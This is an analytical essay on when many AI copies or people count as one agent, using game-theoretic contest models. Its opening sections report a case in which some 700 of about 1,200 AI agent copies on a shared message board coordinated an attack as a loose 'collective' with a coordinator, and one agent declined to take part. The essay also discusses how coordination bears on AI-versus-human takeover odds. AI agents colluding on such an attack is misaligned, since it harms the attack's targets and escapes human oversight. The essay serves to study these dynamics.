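Counting trained models gives a number far below 700. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% from another, GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. If we treated each trained model as a single agent, we couldn't explain why some copies joined and others didn't. What each copy had found out by then explains the difference better than the weights they shared.

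The messages give good reasons to count the copies separately. The agents chose names for themselves and asked one another for information they lacked. When one discovered that the board's founder had the same task, it picked a name to distinguish itself from the founder. At least one agent judged that the others were doing something malicious and decided not to take part.

There are also signs that the participants formed a larger agent. They referred to a "collective", and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of them. The participants developed conventions for saying who was responsible for work and for stopping or vetoing it. Like the court's voting procedure, these conventions could help a group act consistently when its members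 disagree. According to METR, the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

The group was not very unified, though. METR estimates that the coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. It also complained of "too many duplicate efforts", as we would expect from many agents with similar goals and incomplete information. The sacrifices may be less impressive than they look, because some of the agents that took risks for the group believed their own tasks were already in trouble.

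About 1,200 agents used the board at some time during those days, and they worked on many projects besides the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, the roughly 700 attackers made up the vast majority of the agents then using the board, and about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

I would count about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which also briefly formed a loosely organised group agent, much as a firm is an agent and so are its employees. Considering the group is more useful for predicting whether the attack would continue if a few participants dropped out, but predicting who would drop out requires considering the participants one by one. Counting only the group would leave out the agent that refused, and counting only individuals would make the division of labour look like a coincidence.

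This judgement depends on records that were hard to analyse. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They were also studying past events, so they couldn't change an agent's situation and see how it responded. Researchers could do that in an experiment with harmless tasks. They could offer some members of a team a way to succeed at their own tasks by abandoning the team's project, and record how many stayed.

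## How the count of agents changes the predicted winner

Suppose ten people compete against a single rival in a Tullock contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each of the eleven values the prize at 1 and bears a cost of 1 per unit of effort, so nobody is more capable or more motivated than anyone else. If the ten win, each of them enjoys the whole prize, as everyone in a town can enjoy a clean river. The ten should win half the time if they are ten separate agents, and ten times in eleven if they are a single agent.

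### Ten people against one

Let *X* be the total effort of the ten and *y* the rival's effort. If each of the ten decides alone, a little more effort from any of them raises their side's chance of winning at the rate *y*/(*X* + *y*)². Each counts only their own enjoyment of the prize, which is worth 1, so they stop adding effort when *y*/(*X* + *y*)² = 1. The rival stops when *X*/(*X* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *X* = *y* = 1/4, so the chances are even.

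The ten agents might each contribute 0.025, or one might contribute all the effort while the other nine *free-ride*, sharing the benefit without contributing effort themselves. Once the side's total effort reaches 1/4, none of its agents gains by adding more.

Now suppose the ten act as one agent that adds up their interests. The prize is worth 10 to this agent, so it stops adding effort when 10*y*/(*X* + *y*)² = 1. The rival's condition is the same as before, so *X* = 10*y*. The rival's effort falls to 10/121, or about 0.08. The ten make a total effort of about 0.83 and win 10/11 of the time. Each can expect to gain 0.83 instead of 0.475, even though they work more than three times as hard.

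Both results agree with the literature on group contests. *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) models contests between groups of different sizes. Each group has an even chance of winning whatever its size, because the other members cut their effort by exactly as much as a new member adds (Leininger, 2002, *Contests over Public Goods*). *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent* (Cheikbossian, 2019) models a group of *n* people against a single rival. If all of them value the prize equally, the group's chance of winning is 1/2 when its members decide separately and *n*/(*n* + 1) when they decide together.

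In an intermediate case, the ten consist of five couples, each acting as one agent, and the prize is worth 2 to each couple. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, find that when nobody works against their own side, only the member who values the prize most makes any effort. The ten therefore make twice the rival's effort, whichever couple does the work.

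| How the ten decide | Their total effort | Rival's effort | Their chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| In five couples | 0.44 | 0.22 | 67% |
| In two groups of five | 0.69 | 0.14 | 83% |
| All together | 0.83 | 0.08 | 91% |

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If the ten had to split the prize, it would be worth 0.1 to each of them. They would then win one time in eleven if they decided separately and half the time if they decided together.

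Free-riding also matters less if each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, because ten people can share the work before any of them gets tired. If the burden on each person is the square of their effort, the ten win 76% of the time when they decide separately and still 91% when they decide together. *Contests with Endogenously Valued Prizes* includes a more general model by Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1992), in which the prize's value depends on people's tastes and larger groups spend more on lobbying.

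### Weak motivation or divided interests

The prize is worth ten times as much to the ten separate people together as to their rival, but they make only the same total effort because each would rather leave the effort to the others. Someone who mistook them for one agent would conclude that it wanted the prize only as much as its rival did. Similarly, the charity may look half-hearted about the malaria patent because each of its departments is waiting for another to pay for the next trial.

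Conflict within a group can weaken it more than free-riding does if some members would lose from their own side's victory. Baik and Lee give the example of regions competing to host an airport. Some residents want the jobs, while others dread the noise and may spend money to make their own region lose. Depending on the stakes, there can be an equilibrium in which the only person in each region who makes any effort is the one who would suffer most from the airport. To an outsider, such a region looks as though it doesn't want the airport. A body with a tumour may similarly look weak because some of its cells use its resources for their own growth.

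Whether the two sides are equally matched therefore depends on where we draw the boundaries between agents. Each of the ten has the same capability and stake as the rival. If they form a single agent, that agent has ten times the rival's stake, even though the only change is in whose interests each of them considers.

### What people do in experiments

*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews laboratory experiments and finds that the larger group was more likely to win in all those that varied group size, even where the theory predicted otherwise. *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) and *Rent seeking in groups* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2011) both report experiments in which one player competed against a group of four. The model of Katz and colleagues predicts an even chance for the single player,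 but the groups of four spent more and usually won.

Sheremeta also describes an experiment by Kugler and colleagues in which three people competed against five for a prize of 150. When the winners had to split the prize equally, the theory predicted an effort of 7.8 from each of the three and 2.8 from each of the five, which would have given the three about a 63% chance of winning. In the experiment, the five were more likely to win.

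One explanation is that people partly share the interests of the other members of their group. If each of our ten people values another member's gain a third as much as their own, winning is worth 4 to each, and they win 80% of the time. Hu and Treich (2018), in *Intergroup Conflict with Intragroup Altruism*, likewise find that a larger group is more likely to win if its members are altruistic enough towards one another. If this explanation is right, the laboratory groups were somewhere between several agents and one.

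But people also spend too much when they compete alone. Across 30 experiments with individual contestants, median spending was 72% higher than the theory predicted. If everyone enjoyed winning, the prize would be worth more to both sides by the same amount, and their chances would stay even. But if each person spends extra out of confusion, four confused people will together overspend by more than one person does, and the group will win more often even if none of its members is altruistic.

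An experiment with punishment gives clearer evidence that the members were separate agents, since a single agent would have had nobody inside it to punish. Standard theory predicts that letting members punish one another will not change what a group spends. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, an earlier version of the paper by Abbink and colleagues, reports that towards the end of the experiment, groups lost 257% of the predicted amount without punishment and 869% with it. Members' contributions also became more alike. Sheremeta adds that letting members talk to one another helps a group act like one player. In both cases, better cooperation within the groups can make the contest between them more wasteful.

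### Numbers in battles and animal fights

In a physical fight, the larger side's advantage also depends on how it uses its numbers. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two laws describing this during the First World War. Green, Briffa and Cant explain in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests* how biologists apply them to fights between animal groups.

The *linear law* applies when the larger side holds its extra fighters in reserve, so that equal numbers fight at any time. A side's strength is then its number of fighters multiplied by their individual skill. The *square law* applies when everyone fights at once and several fighters can attack the same enemy. Strength is then skill multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, because doubling a side's numbers both doubles the damage it does and halves each fighter's risk of being the next one hit.

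Suppose ten fighters meet eight equally skilled ones. Under the linear law, the ten win with two left. Under the square law, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays the same throughout the fight. It starts at 100 − 64, or 36, so the ten win with six left.

If the ten instead arrive in two groups of five, one after the other, the square law predicts they will lose. The eight defeat the first five and still have the strength of about 6.2 fighters, which is enough to defeat the other five. Under the linear law, the ten win with two left however they arrive. Acting as one therefore matters much more when a side can concentrate its attacks. Free-riding also weakens a group more under the square law, where a group loses three quarters of its strength if half its members stay out of the fight, compared with half under the linear law.

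Lanchester's laws take the number of fighters as given, but members of an animal group don't always join a fight. Green and colleagues explain that animals that are weaker or have less to gain should leave the fighting to others, especially in large groups without close family ties.

Margaret Crofoot and Ian Gilby found signs of this in wild capuchin monkeys when they played recordings of intruders and watched how each monkey reacted (*Cheating Monkeys Undermine Group Strength in Enemy Territory*, 2012). The odds that a monkey ran away rose by 25% for each additional monkey by which its group outnumbered the intruders. Location mattered even more, since the odds of running away were 91% lower at the centre of the group's range than at its edge.

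If the odds that a monkey flees rise by 25% for each monkey by which its group outnumbers the other, this can cancel a large advantage in numbers. Suppose a fifth of the monkeys flee when the groups are equal in size. When fifteen monkeys meet ten, we would then expect about 43% of the larger group and 8% of the smaller one to flee, leaving an average of about 8.5 monkeys in the larger group and 9.2 in the smaller one. This calculation assumes the result holds in real fights, but the experiment recorded only reactions to a loudspeaker.

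In most species, free-riding evidently doesn't cancel the advantage of numbers. Green and colleagues report that group size is the best-supported single measure of a group's fighting ability, with evidence from primates, ants, lions and some birds. Exceptions include the greater ani, a tropical bird whose group size doesn't predict which group wins. Wolf packs with more males can beat larger packs.

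Some groups reduce free-riding by punishing it. The Turkana, a herding people in East Africa, may severely beat and fine warriors who desert or show cowardice on a raid. Such punishment can make a side behave more like one agent without making its members care more about one another.

### When a majority has to act as a coalition

Jessica Taylor's theorem also depends on how well people coordinate, because each group that copies the minority has to coordinate as closely as the minority does.

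In the game described earlier, 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular one split the prize. Suppose ten players secretly agree on a random number. If the other 90 each pick a random number separately, hardly any of them will match it, and together they can expect less than 1% of the prize. If they instead form nine groups of ten, and each group agrees on its own random number, all ten groups have the same chances, so the 90 can expect 90% of the prize.

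The players are equally capable in both cases, and neither case involves effort that a player might want to avoid. The 90 lose because they can't coordinate. For the same reason, humans with 99% of the world's resources amount to 99 rivals for an AI with 1% only if they form groups that can each carry out a plan as coherently as the AI can.

### Is counting only a choice of description?

One could object that the ten people make the same effort, and the same side wins, whether we call them ten agents or one.

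That is true of any particular contest, but the two descriptions can imply different outcomes if the incentives change. Suppose the ten together make an effort of 1/4, and so does their rival. The ten could be separate agents who each value the prize at 1, or a single agent that values it at 1. A sponsor can find out which by promising the ten a bonus of 1 if they win.

If a side's members are separate agents and one of them gets the whole bonus, winning is worth 2 to that person, and the side wins two times in three. If they share the bonus equally, winning is worth only 1.1 to each of them, and the side wins 52% of the time. A single agent that adds up its members' gains would respond the same way in both cases.

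| What the ten are | No bonus | Bonus to one member | Bonus shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents that each value the prize at 1 | 50% | 67% | 52% |
| One agent that values the prize at 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| One agent that values the prize at 10 | 91% | 92% | 92% |

The offer of a binding contract to share the work would distinguish ten separate people from one agent with the odd goal of benefiting whichever member gains most, even though both would respond to the two bonuses in exactly the same way. Separate people would have good reason to sign, since each would gain 0.83 instead of 0.475, and their side would then win 91% of the time. The single agent would have no reason to change its effort. A critic who wanted to keep describing the ten as one agent could revise its goal again, but would have to work out each revision from what the ten people want, and so would still be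 treating them as ten to predict what they do.

The ten may not need a contract if they face the same rival repeatedly. Cheikbossian considers a group whose members share the work until someone shirks and then never cooperate again. By his formula, ten people can keep sharing the work if each values a gain in the next round at least 17% as much as the same gain now. But the threat to stop cooperating is not very believable, because everyone would be better off forgiving the shirker. In a more forgiving arrangement, five of the others take one round off while the shirker and the remaining four do the work. This works only if they value a gain in the next round at least 80% as much as the same gain now. So whether the same ten people behave as one agent or as ten could depend on how patient they are.

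The objection succeeds in one case. If each of the ten cares as much about the others' gains and losses as about their own, and they can coordinate perfectly, we make the same predictions whether we count them as ten agents or as one. If they lost contact, however, each might leave the work to the others, or several might do the same job, and we would have to count them separately to explain the result.

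The bonus test also supports counting the boxer as one agent. He will fight equally hard whether the promoter puts the prize money in his left hand or his right, whereas how hard people in a firm work can depend a great deal on which department gets the bonus.
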